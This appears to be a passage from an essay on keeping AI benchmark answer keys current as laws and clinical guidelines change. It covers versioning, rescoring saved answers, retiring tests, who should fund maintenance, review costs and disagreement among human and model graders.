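| Guidance that changes several times a year, as for lung cancer | At each new version | A major trial |
| Expert rankings of drug harm | Every five years, with a new panel | A new drug becomes common |
| Social expectations about privacy | Every three years, with a new survey | A new practice spreads, such as AI note-taking |

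The yearly interval for clinical guidance comes from the shelf-life calculation, in which a tenth of recommendations needed an update after about 1.4 years. Software can do part of the legal checking. Akarajaradwong and colleagues note that Britain, Australia and Canada publish their statutes as they stood on past dates, so a program could compare the stored text with the current text and send a lawyer only the differences. The program would miss a court ruling that changed what a statute requires without changing its text.

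Clinical sources are becoming easier to date but less stable. Some health bodies now publish "living guidelines", in which they revise individual recommendations as evidence arrives instead of waiting for a new edition. In November 2020, the World Health Organization's living guideline on COVID-19 drugs advised against giving remdesivir to patients in hospital. In September 2022, it suggested the drug for patients with severe illness, though still not for those in critical condition. A developer could copy both dates into an item record. But a living guideline can change at any time, so the developer should follow its update notices as well as checking it once a year.

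### Rescoring old results

When an answer changes, the developer should be able to rescore earlier models without running them again. This requires saving each response with the exact question, the model's version, the date and the version of the answer key. Software can regrade multiple-choice answers almost for free. Free-text answers cost more to regrade, but Fan and colleagues spent only about $100 to have GPT-4o grade the models' answers in LEXam. Most of the money goes to working out the new answer key.

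*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving each version of a test a permanent identifier and showing it wherever the score appears. If a result predates a new version, readers should assume it used the previous one. The original score is still worth keeping beside the corrected one. For example, a model that told a New York patient in June 2026 that her doctor had to refuse was right at the time, but the corrected answer key would mark it wrong.

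A score can change even if the answer key doesn't. Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026) is a private test on Canadian court decisions. In November 2025 the company replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the grader because the model was out of date, and in February 2026 it began running the test several times to reduce error. The public changelog lists both changes, but the test is still called CaseLaw v2, so someone comparing scores from October and December 2025 could easily miss the new grader.

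### Retiring the test

Vals AI no longer runs CaseLaw on new models but keeps the old results online. It says performance has levelled off, although the best score was 79 percent. It had replaced an earlier version when models' scores approached 90 percent. It does not give changed law as the reason in either case.

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven grounds for retiring a benchmark, including models having memorised the answers, too many errors in the labels, and a shift in what the labels mean. The list has no separate item for a change in the law, which is closest to a shift in meaning or an assumption that no longer holds. They say a failed assumption usually calls for retiring the whole test, but that would be excessive for most legal changes. New York's assisted dying law, for example, would require new answers to some questions about New York, while the rest of a test on assisted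 dying could stay in use.

San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for retiring a test. A whole test could sensibly be retired when tracing and correcting its answers would take more work than writing new items. Tests such as MedLaw, whose prompts instructed GPT-4 to leave out legal citations, could reach that point early because their answers are harder to trace. San Joaquin and colleagues also want a public report that explains the decision and how to interpret past scores, and names any replacement. Researchers would keep access to the old test, which anyone studying superseded answers would need.

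### Who should maintain the key?

The best account of the institutional problem is by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, in *There is no free benchmark*, which the journal *PNAS* published in July 2026. They consider who could run public tests of legal AI:

- Companies that sell legal AI have money and technical skill, but they benefit from tests that flatter their products.
- Law firms know how lawyers use these systems, but they have reason to hide useful results from competitors.
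- Academics can design rigorous tests, but they gain little from updating one, because journals and conferences reward novelty.
- Public bodies have a duty to represent everyone, but most lack the staff and funding.

Guha and colleagues therefore propose a different arrangement for each budget. With ample money, one independent institution could run everything itself and repeat the tests regularly. The US standards agency NIST has done this for face recognition since 1994, using private data so that companies can't prepare for the exact test. With about a tenth as much, an organisation could coordinate a consortium in which public bodies choose the tasks, academics design the tests and law firms supply money and expertise. With about a hundredth of the largest budget, it could offer grants for narrow projects, starting with systems used by people who can't afford a lawyer.

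The grant that pays for a benchmark may run out before any relevant law changes, so a funder that wants the benchmark to last should set aside money for later reviews. A consortium seems better suited to maintaining a benchmark on weighing harms, because no single profession follows all the relevant standards. A medical society could report new clinical guidance and a law school could check new statutes, and neither would need control over the scoring.

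*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) keeps its 81 German law cases unpublished so that developers can't train models on the solutions, but this also prevents outside lawyers from noticing outdated answers. Maintainers of a private test could publish a list of the statutes and guideline editions its answer key relies on without releasing any questions.

### What a review costs

Jiang and colleagues, who studied how tests of factual knowledge become outdated, give a rare figure for the cost of updating answers. When a reviewer asked whether their method was practical, they replied that finding current answers to 798 time-sensitive questions had cost $49.53, or about six cents each. Web searches cost $48.50, and using a commercial model to extract some of the answers cost $1.03. The total excludes the cost of running another model on their own hardware and the time people spent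 checking results.

A legal or clinical review would cost far more because people would have to do most of it. The three legal experts who tested LEXam's automated grading each took about ten hours to mark 50 answers, or 12 minutes per answer. At that pace, one person would need about 160 hours to review 798 items. This would cost about $2,400 at the $15 an hour that *Can LLMs Time Travel?* paid Chinese law students, or about $32,000 for a lawyer charging $200 an hour. A second reviewer would double the cost. These are only rough estimates, because checking whether a rule has changed is a different task from marking an answer.

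Covering more places also makes a benchmark more expensive. Guha and colleagues point out that US eviction rules depend on both state and local law, so a thorough test might need a separate answer for every county, every year. Full access to American case law also usually requires a subscription to one of a few commercial services. A developer with little money would do better to research the law properly in five states than to cover all fifty without looking it up.

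### Objections to a key that changes

People use benchmarks to compare models over time, and changing the answer key makes that harder. If one model scores 80 percent in 2026 and another scores 85 percent on a revised key in 2027, the difference could come from the key. Rescoring the saved answers with the same key solves this for questions that both models answered, but it can't help with new questions if the developer has withdrawn the older model. Keeping the old key would also make the comparison unfair, since a model that learned New York's new law would appear to have got worse.

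Frequent revisions also give interested parties more chances to apply pressure. A company that sells an image generator might argue for a generous reading of "adequate safeguards" under the AI Act, and campaigners might want the answer to a question about assisted dying changed as soon as a parliament votes. Freezing the answer key can serve someone's interests too. San Joaquin and colleagues note that AI companies have little incentive to retire tests on which their models do well.

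One proposal is a formal appeals process with a named contact, a deadline and a board of independent experts. Rules set in advance would also help. For example, a legal answer could change only on the day the new law takes effect, with a public log of every revision. Ethical questions have no official date of change, so if a new panel disagrees with an old one, the developer could publish both panels' votes instead of replacing the old ones.

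The objection about graders is harder to answer. Giving credit for reasons makes a score depend less on a verdict that may change, but it brings in the grader's own views. Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which many markers regraded the same German law exam answers. On a scale from 0 to 18, the harshest and most generous marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average. Two typical markers would differ by less, because the gap between extremes grows with the number of markers. But even in LEXam, pairs of experts differed by an average of about two points out of ten.

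Automated graders have biases too. On average, GPT-4o scored LEXam answers 1.19 points higher than the experts did, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored them 0.39 points lower. Fan and colleagues use the lowest score from three models, which limits the benefit a model gets from a grader in its own family. This also makes the grading stricter, and GPT-5 scored 70 out of 100 even though each of the three graders separately gave it between 76 and 78.

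A model used as a grader can be out of date. If its training ended before August 2026, it might mark down a correct statement of New York's assisted dying law. Cymbler and colleagues avoid this risk by having software check answers for specific numbers and phrases. This method works for a tax rate or a yes-or-no legal verdict, but it can't be used to assess whether a response gives serious consideration to a dying patient's fear of pressure from relatives.

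The developer still needs people or models to judge how well a response weighs harms. Giving these graders the item record would at least settle what the law was on the relevant date, and scoring the legal verdict separately would keep their moral views out of that score. The developer should also publish how far the graders disagreed. If three graders give a response 4, 6 and 9 out of 10, the separate marks are more informative than the average of 6.3.
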